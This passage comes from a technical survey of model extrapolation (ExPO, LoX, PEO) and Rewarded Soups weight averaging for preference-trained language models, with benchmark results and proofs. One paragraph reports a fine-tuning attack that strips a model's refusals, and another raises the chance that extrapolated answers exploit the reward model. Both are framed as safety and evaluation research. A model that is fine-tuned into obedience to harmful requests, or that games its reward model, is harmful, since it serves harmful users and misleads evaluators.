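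The best α also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With AdaGrad it was 15, far above the values for AdamW, which Zheng and colleagues used elsewhere. AdaGrad divides each step by a running total of past gradients, so its steps shrink during training, and the smaller Δθ needs a larger α to move the weights the same distance. Because α depends on the training settings, a developer can't copy a value from another project.

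A theoretical result on a related method describes the same tension between speed and error. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied DPO in several rounds, with new preference data in each round. After each round they extrapolate from the previous round's model past the newest one, and use the result as the starting point for the next round. Under their assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible reward has two parts, which for T rounds with N preference pairs each grow roughly as

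optimisation error: (1 − α)β/T  statistical error: √(T/N) / (β(1 − α))

Here α lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0.5 halves the error from training too briefly and doubles the error from limited data. Extrapolation is therefore worthwhile when training is short and the data are plentiful and clean. The theorem covers repeated rounds, where later training can correct an overshoot, but ExPO has no later round.

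### Models that other developers had already trained

The zephyr-7b study used one training recipe. To see whether the effect was more general, Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve released models with between 1.8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

- Zephyr alpha and beta, and three sizes of Tülu 2, which their developers trained with DPO on a fixed dataset
- Snorkel's Mistral model and a Llama 3 model, trained with several rounds of DPO
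- Starling alpha and beta, and three sizes of InternLM2, trained with reinforcement learning

All twelve models improved, by up to 4.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.37 points out of ten on MT-Bench. These gains are smaller than those for the short zephyr-7b runs, as expected for models that their developers had finished training. Seven of the twelve did best at α = 0.5, the top of the search range, so higher values might produce larger gains, though perhaps also more side effects.

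Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated models trained with seven alternatives to DPO: RRHF, SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO, KTO, R-DPO and SimPO. Other researchers had released these models, which are based on Mistral and Llama 3 and differ mainly in the loss function used for preference training. Extrapolation generally improved them, but the Mistral model trained with KTO gained nothing. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only the Mistral version failed to improve.

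The Llama 3 models in this experiment came from the study that introduced SimPO, and a later test casts doubt on what their weight differences represent. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-scored that study's released Llama 3 models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-trained model it tested scored below the supervised baseline, although the same training methods had improved scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. This happened on both the original prompts and the hard prompts in a newer version of the benchmark.

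ExPO needs a Δθ that improves the model. In *LSC-DPO*, which did not involve extrapolation, whether preference training improved the model depended on the judge and the prompts. If preference training lowers a model's score on hard prompts, extrapolating the same change would probably lower it further, even while the AlpacaEval score continued to rise.

### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

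In the first version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues also tried ExPO on four pairs of models that were not a supervised checkpoint and a model preference-trained from it, with α from 0.1 to 0.5.

| θ0 | θ1 | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Pretrained model and its supervised fine-tuned version | Reward fell |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Supervised models from different pretrained models | Model collapsed easily |
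| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106 | Two supervised models from the same pretrained model | No gain |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B (both chat versions) | Two RLHF models from the same pretrained model | No gain |

The collapse of the second pair fits the evidence that models without a shared training history are not linearly connected.

For the OpenChat and Gemma pairs, Zheng and colleagues propose a different reason. When θ1 was not trained from θ0, the reward may rise along the line, peak between the two models and then fall. The newer model can then be better than the older one but already past the peak, so extrapolating makes it worse. A developer could check for this beforehand by measuring the reward at, say, t = 0.8 and t = 1. If the reward is lower at t = 1, extrapolation is unlikely to help.

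Results with OpenChat 3.5-0106 show that the relationship between the checkpoints matters more than the models themselves. ExPO gave no gain when this model was θ1 and the earlier OpenChat was θ0. It worked well, with a best α of 0.5, when OpenChat 3.5-0106 was θ0 and θ1 was Starling beta, which its developers trained from that checkpoint.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a model that generates traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. One copy of the model learned to produce realistic traffic and another dangerous situations. Extrapolating along the line through the two copies quickly made the model unstable, with rewards dropping sharply just outside the segment between them. Adding multiples of each learned preference vector was much more stable and pushed the behaviour further in the intended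 direction.

ExPO can fail even with the right pair of checkpoints. Storm-7B, a language model trained through several rounds of DPO with a penalty on long answers, collapsed at α = 0.1, the smallest value in Zheng and colleagues' usual search. Training may have already moved the model so far from its starting point that going another tenth of that distance stopped its outputs from making sense. That would match the trend in the zephyr-7b runs, where more training left less room for extrapolation. One case can't establish the cause, but it shows that even a small α needs testing.

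### Why extrapolation merging appears to disagree

The failure with a pretrained model and its supervised version seems to conflict with later work by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), who report in *Extrapolation Merging* that extrapolation improves models after supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They kept the two best checkpoints from each training run, extrapolated both away from the pretrained model with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and averaged the results.

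Both groups extrapolated from a pretrained model through a supervised one, over the same range of α, so the checkpoints do not explain the disagreement. However, Zheng and colleagues scored answers with a reward model trained to predict preferences, while Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on exams, mathematics and programming problems. Supervised training does not aim directly at either measure, but it can greatly change a model's score on a particular benchmark. In some of Lin and colleagues' results, extrapolation continues that change.

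| Model and benchmark | Pretrained | Supervised | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.3 | 41.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, Chinese university entrance exam questions (GaoKaoBench) | 44.2 | 67.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming (HumanEval) | 33.5 | 38.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, Chinese general knowledge (CMMLU) | 83.1 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

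Extrapolation often raised the scores that fine-tuning had raised and usually further lowered those it had lowered. Lin and colleagues found the same with a small Gemma 2 model. Its supervised version was worse than the pretrained one on GSM8K and on a second programming test, and its scores on both fell steadily as α grew. In one exception, fine-tuning raised Qwen1.5-14B's HumanEval score from 63.4 to 64.0, but extrapolation lowered it to 60.4.

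The average improvements also come from fewer benchmarks than they appear to. For the Qwen2-7B checkpoint in the table, the average over five benchmarks rose from 67.6 to 70.9. The entire increase came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because the changes on the other four benchmarks cancelled out. Such a large gain may partly reflect learning to present answers in the expected format, which extrapolation would strengthen like any other learned behaviour.

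Lin and colleagues also reported results on the same benchmarks they used to choose the checkpoints, the values of α and the final average, which exaggerates small gains. For Mistral Nemo, the final model is only 0.5 points better than the best supervised checkpoint, after a search through many candidates. Extrapolation did not help one of its two supervised checkpoints, whose five scores average 48.5, compared with 48.4 after extrapolation. The paper prints that checkpoint's average as 45.5, which would make extrapolation appear to add 2.9 points.

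Their final averaging step adds less than extrapolation does. For Qwen2-7B, averaging the two supervised checkpoints without extrapolating them gave 68.2, the better extrapolated model reached 70.9, and the average of the two extrapolated models reached 71.3. Together, the two studies suggest that extrapolation can further improve whatever training was still improving when it stopped. This can happen after supervised training as well as preference training, but supervised training often doesn't improve the quality that a preference model measures.

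### Longer answers and lost abilities

Extrapolation also amplifies unwanted changes, most clearly the increase in answer length. In the random-data runs, the best α roughly doubled the average answer length at 10% and 20% of training and increased it by almost half at 40%. At higher values of α, the reward dropped sharply and the models began to produce gibberish or failed to stop writing.

Response length accounts for much of the short runs' gain in the judge's win rates. Extrapolation raised the 10% run's raw win rate by 12.0 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 5.8. The gains were 14.2 and 8.4 points for the 20% run, and 5.6 and 2.0 points for the 40% run. Correcting for length therefore removed more than half of the gain for the 10% and 40% runs. For the full run, it reduced the gain only from 3.3 to 2.8 points.

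The starting model's answers may have been too brief, so some of the added text may have been useful. The gains that remain after controlling for length suggest that the answers also improved in other ways, although the judge's other biases may have contributed to those gains.

A second side effect is the alignment tax, the loss of ability on other tasks that comes with preference optimisation. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues reported slight gains on other tasks after extrapolation, but in the later version they concluded that ExPO can worsen this loss. Scores rose on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and fell on GSM8K.

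The extra loss of other abilities was usually smaller for the twelve released models than for the short zephyr-7b runs. Zheng and colleagues see this as a trade-off between training compute and the loss of other abilities. The less compute a developer uses for training, the further they have to extrapolate, and the more of its other abilities the model may lose. The comparison of 3 GPU-hours with 12 doesn't account for this loss. Some developers do the opposite of ExPO and move the weights back towards θ0 to recover such abilities.

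The gain for the seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 model on MT-Bench also changed between versions of the paper, falling from 0.66 points to 0.08. On a ten-point scale, 0.66 would be a substantial improvement, while 0.08 is too small to notice. The later figures and the later account of the alignment tax deserve more weight, but a shift this large also shows how sensitive benchmark results can be to the details of an evaluation.

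A model can also get worse in some respects while its headline score rises. In their work on flexible realignment, Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train a small layer added on top of Qwen2.5-7B, then extrapolated the model's logits, as DeRa does, instead of its weights. Raising t from 1 to 2 increased the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.7% to 31.0% and its first-turn MT-Bench score from 8.21 to 8.51. But its score on the second turn, where the user asks a follow-up question, fell from 6.70 to 5.58.

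The supervised model had scored 7.01 on second turns, so preference training had already lowered the score somewhat, and extrapolation lowered it much further. AlpacaEval consists of single instructions, so it cannot detect this drop. A developer who chose t by that benchmark alone would have picked a model noticeably worse at holding a conversation.

### Tests by other groups

The most direct independent test of ExPO-style extrapolation comes from safety research. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop later fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, which often happens even when the new training data are harmless. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then extrapolated the weight difference in two ways. One used the full Δθ, as ExPO does. The other, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), split the change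 in each weight matrix into independent directions and amplified only the largest few.

Extrapolating the full difference made the answers worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.60 at α = 1 and to 1.53 at α = 1.25, where the outputs began to break down. Scores for clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement also fell. Extrapolating only the six largest directions at α = 1.25 gave coherent text and a helpfulness of 1.79, although many of the sample replies to harmful requests were just "No". This version's outputs broke down at α = 1.5. Perin and colleagues think that the smaller directions contain mostly noise, which full extrapolation amplifies.

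These results confirm that ExPO can easily overshoot, but they do not show that it fails when a developer chooses α carefully. The models had trained for three epochs, and the α values were much larger than the 0.1 to 0.5 that Zheng and colleagues used for finished models. Perin and colleagues also chose α for safety and did not search for the value that gave the most helpful answers.

Full extrapolation did not reliably protect the refusals either. In one attack, ten training examples taught the model to be an absolutely obedient assistant. Without extrapolation, the attacked model then gave fully unsafe answers to 84% of harmful requests. With full extrapolation, the rate was 51% at α = 0.5, but 86% at α = 0.75 and 85% at α = 1. Amplifying the 100 largest directions at α = 1 reduced the rate to 7%. With six directions and α = 1.25, the rate averaged 42% but ranged from 12% to 77% across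 three runs.

LoX worked more consistently against other kinds of fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, the unsafe rate was 9% with LoX and 63% without it. After training on an ordinary instruction dataset, it was 7% with LoX and 52% without it. So for safety, the useful part of the weight difference seems to lie in a few directions, and multiplying the whole difference is a poor way to strengthen that part.

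*PEO* (Liu, 2025) obtained much better results by extrapolating two preferences at once. It used DPO to train one model to be more helpful and another to be more harmless, averaged them, and then added further multiples of both weight differences. With Llama 3 8B, the helpfulness score on AlpacaEval instructions rose from 3.7 for the model trained on helpfulness to 12.1 after extrapolation. The harm score, where lower is better, fell from −11.2 for the model trained on harmlessness to −12.2. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B also improved on both measures, but gained less in helpfulness.

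These scores come from a reward model and a cost model, and the main results include no human ratings or comparisons by a separate judge. Helpfulness rose more than twice as much during extrapolation as during training. That larger gain could reflect much better answers, or answers that exploit the reward model once they move outside the range it learned from, and reward scores alone are not enough to tell which. On one of the five sets of prompts, the extrapolated Llama 3 model even scored slightly worse on harmlessness than the one trained for harmlessness.

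Evidence on somewhat newer models comes mainly from combining outputs. Using the DeRa formula at t = 2, Zhu and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.2% to 28.6% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 25.2% to 36.5%. Scores on both turns of MT-Bench also improved. These gains are larger than any that Zheng and colleagues found for a finished model, so fully trained models can still gain a lot from extrapolation.

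Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, got worse on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on both turns of MT-Bench. The MT-Bench results are the safer evidence, because the paper prints the same pair of AlpacaEval win rates for both models, which is probably a copying error. The 3B model nevertheless improved on Arena-Hard, from 11.6% to 19.8%. ExPO only approximates the method that produced these figures, so it may do worse than they suggest, as it did in the direct comparison on zephyr-7b-beta.

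Extrapolating during training has brought more modest gains. He and colleagues tested their method on a Mistral 7B model over three rounds of DPO. The model's length-controlled win rate reached 31.7%, 1.8 points above the same procedure without extrapolation. After two rounds its raw win rate was 37.5%, about the same as ordinary training reached after three, and its answers were noticeably shorter. Unlike ExPO, their method extrapolates only between rounds, never on the final model, so the next round of training can correct each overshoot.

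Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the zephyr-7b study, a comparison in which people judged answers from ExPO models, or tests of ExPO on chat models released in 2025 or 2026. Zheng and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, chose α with a single reward model, and relied on GPT-4-class judges for final scores. Developers now train models for longer and in more stages. The zephyr-7b runs and Storm-7B suggest that this leaves less to gain from extrapolation, but the results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 suggest the opposite.

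## How Rewarded Soups average models, and what they assume

ExPO searches for one better model, while Rewarded Soups produces a range of models with different trade-offs between rewards, so each user can have the one that suits them.

### One training run for every trade-off

Suppose a developer has one reward for the completeness of a news summary and another for its factual accuracy. Some users would give up detail to avoid errors, and others would not. Developers usually choose a weighting before training, such as 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, and train one model on the weighted sum. Rame and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to engineers, who have to guess what users want before any user has seen the model. Users' preferences can also change after training.

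Multi-objective training (MORL) avoids the guess by training a separate model for each of many weightings, then giving each user the model that scores best by that user's preferences. A small change in preferences can call for a very different model, so the weightings have to be closely spaced. With steps of 0.1, two rewards require 11 training runs, three require 66 and five require 1,001. The developer also has to store the model from each run.

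Rewarded Soups need only one run per reward, so two, three or five runs in these cases. Every other trade-off comes from averaging.

### The recipe

1. Train one model per reward, all from the same starting model and with the same algorithm and settings. This gives N specialists with weights θ1 to θN.
2. Draw many sets of mixing coefficients λ and build the averaged model Σ λ_i θ_i for each set. Run these models on validation examples and keep the one that scores highest on the user's own reward.
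3. Deploy the averaged weights as an ordinary model.

The second step takes some computing time but no training. A user who can state their preferences as numerical weights μ, one per reward, can skip the search and set λ = μ. Adding another reward later requires training only one more model.

In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. During PPO, they changed only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. This training lasted one or two passes through the data, with a KL penalty of 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for other tasks. Interpolating separately trained adapters is still a common baseline. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) used it in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*,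 where their jointly trained adapters did better.

The name comes from the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues, which average models trained on the same objective, usually with equal coefficients. This evens out accidental differences between runs. A rewarded soup averages models trained with the same settings but different objectives, and λ sets the trade-off between them. A greedy soup can also drop a poor run, but dropping a specialist from a rewarded soup removes the model trained on that reward.

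Rame and colleagues tested whether an ordinary soup, which averages models trained on the same reward, could cover the same range of trade-offs as a rewarded soup. They trained image-captioning models on two scores for word overlap with human captions, BLEU1 and ROUGE. Interpolating between two models trained on the same score covered only a small part of the range. Averaging two runs per score and then interpolating between the two averages combined the benefits of both methods.

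### The connectivity and coverage hypotheses

The method relies on two assumptions, which Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses because no theory guarantees them for real networks. The first is a form of linear mode connectivity. For every choice of λ and every reward R_k,

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

A mixture must score at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. If one specialist scores 8 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 and 6, their equal mixture must score at least 6 for completeness and 4 for accuracy.

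The usual definition of linear mode connectivity, for example in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), concerns two models with comparable losses. Specialists deliberately differ in their scores on each reward, so the averaged model has to be compared with the linear interpolation between those scores, and the condition has to hold for all the rewards at once.

The connectivity hypothesis sets a fairly low bar, since it requires only that averaging weights is no worse than choosing a specialist at random. A developer could reach the right-hand side of the inequality without averaging any weights, by sending each prompt to specialist i with probability λ_i. But that would require keeping all the specialists, while averaging produces a single model.

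The coverage hypothesis is much stronger. It requires that for every model on the Pareto front, some λ gives a mixture with the same rewards. Mixtures could beat a random choice at every λ and still lie well below the front.

Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues define the front as the best models that fine-tuning can reach from the same start with the same method. They use MORL models to estimate where it lies. Comparing soups with these models can disprove the coverage hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If a MORL model beats every soup on both rewards, the soups have missed part of the front. If the soups match the MORL models, both could still fall short of the front.

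Some soups scored above the MORL models, so MORL underestimated the front in those cases. The captioning task also provides direct evidence against strict coverage. Rame and colleagues trained a third model on an equal mix of the two scores, and interpolating between the specialists and this model gave a better front than interpolating between the two specialists alone.

### From coverage to the user's own reward

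Rame and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that, if the coverage hypothesis holds, then for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the proxy rewards, R̂ = Σ μ_i R_i, some soup maximises that reward. Let θ be a model that maximises R̂. No other model can score higher than θ on every proxy, because its weighted sum would then be higher too. So θ lies on the front, and by hypothesis some soup has exactly the same rewards as θ and therefore also maximises R̂.

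The lemma guarantees that a suitable λ exists but does not give its value. It also requires the user's reward to be linear in the proxies, which Rame and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For example, a user who rejects every summary with an accuracy score below 8, however complete it is, does not have a linear reward.

The argument in the proof extends to this user, because it only requires that the reward never falls when all the proxies rise. The more serious exceptions are users who want something that none of the proxies measures, or a moderate amount of something, such as medium-length answers. For these users, the best model may not be on the front.

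### What the theory shows for quadratic rewards

To find conditions under which coverage would hold, Rame and colleagues treat each reward as a quadratic function of the weights, with a single peak at the specialist trained on it. Close to a peak, this is a reasonable approximation for any smooth function. In the simplest case, the reward falls equally fast in every direction:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

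Here η_i is the curvature of reward i, and ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance from the specialist. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum Σ μ_i R_i to zero gives its maximum:

θ̂ = Σ μ_i η_i θ_i / Σ μ_i η_i

Lemma 2 shows that this point is itself an average of the specialists, so a soup can reach it exactly, with each λ_i proportional to μ_i η_i. The user's weights are therefore not always the right mixing coefficients. If two rewards matter equally but the second has four times the curvature, the best soup is 20% θ1 and 80% θ2, because the second reward falls faster with distance from θ2 than the first does with distance from θ1.

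*Merge and Guide* (2025) states a theorem that, in the same setting, another merging method beats Rewarded Soups. This is consistent with Lemma 2 because the soup in that theorem uses λ = μ. With the coefficients from Lemma 2, the soup is already at the maximum, so no method could beat it.

Lemma 3 covers two rewards whose curvatures vary from one weight to another. The user's reward is (1 − μ)R1 + μR2, and the soup is (1 − λ)θ1 + λθ2. For each weight, divide the larger of the two curvatures by the smaller, and let M be the largest ratio found anywhere in the network. Let Δ1 be the amount by which R1 drops between its own specialist and the other one, and Δ2 the same for R2. When both drops equal Δ, the best soup falls short of the best possible model by at most

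μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² Δ / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M]

Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, so Δ = 1, and the user weighs both rewards equally, so μ = 0.5. The best soup is the midpoint. If the rewards are quadratic, moving halfway from one specialist to the other lowers the first one's reward by a quarter of the full drop, so the soup scores 0.75 on both rewards. Either specialist alone, or a random choice between them, would give this user 0.5. The bound is 0.0625/2.25, or about 0.028, for M = 2, and 5.0625/30.25, or about 0.167, for M = 10.

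| Largest curvature ratio M | Reward of best soup | Largest possible shortfall | Highest possible reward | Share of the possible gain over one specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.778 | at least 90% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.917 | at least 60% |
| no limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | at least 50% |

M does not affect the soup's own score, only how much better another model could be. This shortfall is smaller for users with lopsided preferences. For example, it is below 0.04 at M = 10 and μ = 0.1.

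### Why a single coefficient falls short

The shortfall arises because a rewarded soup applies the same λ to every weight in the network. A model with just two weights, x and y, shows the problem. Put the first specialist at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1), with these rewards:

R1 = 1 − (10/11)x² − (1/11)y²
R2 = 1 − (1/11)(x − 1)² − (10/11)(y − 1)²

R1 depends mainly on x, and R2 mainly on y. The best compromise is at about (0.09, 0.91), with x close to the first specialist's value and y close to the second's, and it scores 0.917 on both rewards. But every soup has x = y, and the best one, at (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.75. The gap of 0.167 equals the bound for M = 10, so no tighter bound is possible in general.

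In a larger network, each weight has its own ideal coefficient. The shortfall is the variance of these coefficients, counting more heavily the weights on which the specialists differ widely and to which the rewards are sensitive. M can therefore make the shortfall look worse than it is, because M is the most extreme ratio in the whole network. A single weight among billions could make it enormous while having almost no effect on the result.

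The proof also gives a practical formula for the best single coefficient:

λ = μΔ2 / [(1 − μ)Δ1 + μΔ2]

A developer can check whether λ = μ is the right choice by scoring each specialist on both rewards. It is right only if each reward drops by the same amount from its own specialist to the other. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with specialists at (1, 1) and (3, −1), in which the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first. For a user who weighs the rewards equally, the best model is at (2, −0.6), which is not on the line between the specialists. The soup with λ = 0.5 is at (2, 0) and has a weighted reward of −3.5, compared with −2.6 for the best model.

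Xie and colleagues use the example to argue for training the ingredients on mixtures of rewards. But the formula above gives λ = 0.71, which raises the soup's reward to −2.86. So about 70% of the shortfall in their example comes from setting λ equal to the user's weights, and the rest comes from using one coefficient for both x and y. Searching for λ on validation data, as in the original recipe, would recover most of the shortfall.

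Some methods already use a separate coefficient for each weight. Fisher merging, for example, weights each parameter by an estimate of its curvature. Rame and colleagues suggest combining it with Rewarded Soups, but they expect the estimates to be hard to compute for models with billions of parameters. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reduces the computation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep. It tested this on text classifiers with a merging rule from *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023), which uses curvature to correct for mismatched gradients between models. The reused estimates worked about as well as the full ones, but merging with either was only slightly better than plain averaging.

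Wortsman and colleagues also found a modest gain when they learned the coefficients of their CLIP soup by gradient descent. One coefficient per model gave 80.89% accuracy on ImageNet, and a separate coefficient for each layer gave 81.37%. The ideal coefficients may vary more when rewards conflict, which these experiments did not test. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) addresses conflicting rewards with coefficients that depend on the layer and the context.

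### Averaged weights as averaged predictions

A different argument for Rewarded Soups looks at the models' outputs. Lemma 4 says that if two specialists have similar weights, averaging their weights gives nearly the same output as running both models and averaging their predictions:

f((1 − λ)θ1 + λθ2) ≈ (1 − λ)f(θ1) + λf(θ2)

Expanding each specialist's output around the averaged model shows why averaging weights approximates averaging predictions. The first-order terms cancel in the weighted sum, so the remaining error shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the specialists. Wortsman and colleagues saw the approximation weaken at high learning rates, where averaging predictions gave better results than averaging weights.

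For a language model, f can stand for the logits, and averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

π(y|x) ∝ π1(y|x)^(1−λ) · π2(y|x)^λ

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this product is the optimal policy for the weighted reward when λ = μ. The proof uses the closed form for KL-penalised training, in which each specialist is proportional to π_ref · exp(R_i/β). Multiplying two such expressions gives π_ref · exp([(1 − λ)R1 + λR2]/β), which is the optimum for the weighted reward under the same penalty.

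This can produce a compromise that neither specialist favours. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and β = 0.2. Answer A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.8 on both.

| Model | A | B | C | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 73% | under 1% | 27% | 0.94 | 0.22 |
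| Second specialist | under 1% | 73% | 27% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Random choice of specialist | 37% | 37% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Averaged logits | 15% | 15% | 69% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each specialist gives answer C some probability and the other's top answer almost none, so multiplying their probabilities favours C. A soup that behaved this way would easily satisfy the connectivity hypothesis.

This explanation fits language models better than the quadratic one because it allows for the KL penalty. But it requires that the specialists were trained to convergence with the same β and reference model, and that the logits change almost linearly with the weights between them. ExPO needs a similar linearity, but beyond the trained model instead of between two trained models. As in DeRa, averaging logits one token at a time only approximates the product over whole answers.

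Shi and colleagues also prove that no general guarantee is possible for averaging weights. They construct a network and rewards for which, under a KL penalty, the best model for a weighted reward is not among the averaged models. The network in the proof can be almost any continuous function of its weights, so the result does not show how often the hypothesis fails in practice.

If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their logits. If they differ in an attention layer, reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves a specialist's behaviour unchanged but can ruin the average. This is another reason to fine-tune the specialists from the same starting weights, since fine-tuning is then unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices.

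### How well the assumptions fit real training

The quadratic lemmas assume that each specialist is at the global maximum of its own reward. Real specialists fall short of that maximum because of the KL penalty, and training for only one or two passes through the data may end before they converge even on the penalised objective. *Merge and Guide* also reports that the model trained on a single reward is not always the best model for that reward.

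The KL penalty is the easier problem to fix. The lemmas can use R_i − β · KL in place of R_i, since a fully trained specialist maximises this penalised reward. When all the specialists have the same β, the weighted average of their penalised rewards equals the weighted average of their rewards, minus the same penalty. A strong penalty might help, because the objectives would then share much of their curvature, bringing M closer to 1. But the result would be near-optimal for the penalised rewards, not necessarily for the rewards alone.

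Merging may depend on the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with four possible answers and no penalty. The first answer earns 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the second earns the reverse. One of the other two earns 0.5 on both rewards, and the last earns 0 on both. Each specialist always gives the answer that earns 1 on its own reward, so their outputs don't show which of the other two answers is the better compromise. With a KL penalty, each specialist would keep some probability on every answer, and more on the answer that earns 0.5 than on the one that earns 0.

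Stopping early is harder to correct for. Suppose the starting model is at (0, 0), the two rewards have equal curvature and peak at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each reward is 1 minus the squared distance from its peak. If both specialists stop halfway, their average is at (0.25, 0.25) and scores 0.375 on each reward, while the best compromise, at (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5. Both specialists stopped short of their peaks, which is the kind of unfinished training ExPO depends on, so the soup is worse than the best compromise even though M = 1.

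Nobody appears to have measured M for a language model, so the bound in Lemma 3 does not predict how well any particular soup will do. It is more useful for identifying when soups should do poorly. Rame and colleagues expect rewards that conflict more strongly to have less similar curvatures, and therefore a larger M. They also expect specialists trained on such rewards to end up further apart, which weakens Lemma 4 and could break connectivity altogether. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) also warns that merging very different specialists can produce a model that does badly on every objective.

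A shared starting point does not always prevent this. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between adapters trained from the same base model with different methods, and measured the loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems. The loss changed steadily between some pairs, but rose sharply past the midpoint between a model trained with DPO and one trained with another method, RIFT. The measure penalises models that reason at length before answering, as the DPO model did, but the paper concludes that interpolation damaged the model even after allowing for this. Rewarded Soups keep the training method fixed and change only the reward, which should make such a rise less likely, but a developer still has to test the interpolated models.

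## How close Rewarded Soups come to the best trade-offs

In Rame and colleagues' comparison, soups usually came close to MORL models while needing only one training run per reward. They fell behind when the rewards conflicted strongly. Later methods have produced better trade-offs than soups, but their developers ran most of the tests.

### The original language experiments

In the two most informative experiments, LLaMA-7B wrote one-sentence summaries, first of Reuters news articles and then of Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness, and another scored faithfulness to the source. For each experiment, Rame and colleagues trained several MORL models, enough to trace a whole front for comparison.

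The soups' front lay above the straight line between the specialists' scores, as the connectivity hypothesis requires, and had much the same shape as the MORL front. The table gives the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. It includes a captioning experiment that used two measures of word overlap as rewards.

| Task | Rewarded Soups | MORL |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
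| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions (BLEU1 and ROUGE) | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The rewards have different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The soups' area was 8% larger than MORL's on news and 1% smaller on Reddit. A 1% difference could easily come from the randomness of training.

For one news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the completeness specialist included so much detail that it hit the length limit mid-sentence, while the faithfulness specialist wrote only that the violence had caused widespread panic and death. With λ = 0.4 on the faithfulness specialist, the soup wrote a complete sentence that included the death toll and foreign officials' reaction. A model can apparently raise its faithfulness score by leaving things out, which is a weakness in the reward, not in the averaging.

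The mixtures stayed fluent, and their perplexity under two other language models changed smoothly with λ. However, the training setup limited outputs to 16–32 tokens, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a soup stays coherent over a long answer.

Rame and colleagues also tested soups on Stack Exchange answers, film reviews and a conversational assistant. The soups' fronts again lay above the straight line and passed through the result of a MORL model trained on an equal mix of the rewards. But all the reward models in these tasks scored roughly the same thing, whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Specialists trained on such similar rewards should be easy to average. This also applies to a test that averaged four assistant models, each trained on a different reward model.

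### Captions, images and a simulated humanoid

The rewards conflicted more clearly in the captioning experiments, where training on BLEU1 alone lowered ROUGE. BLEU1 counts matching words and favours precision, while ROUGE favours coverage of the human caption. For every weighting of these two rewards, setting λ equal to the user's weights came close to the best soup, and so did choosing λ on separate data.

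Mixtures also outperformed both specialists on metrics that neither was trained on. This matters for users whose preferences are not a weighted sum of the training rewards, since Lemma 1 does not cover those preferences.

Rame and colleagues then averaged five captioning models, one for each of five metrics. The averaged model beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words. The starting model's developers had already optimised it for CIDEr, and further training on that metric did not help, so Rame and colleagues used the starting model as the CIDEr model in the average.

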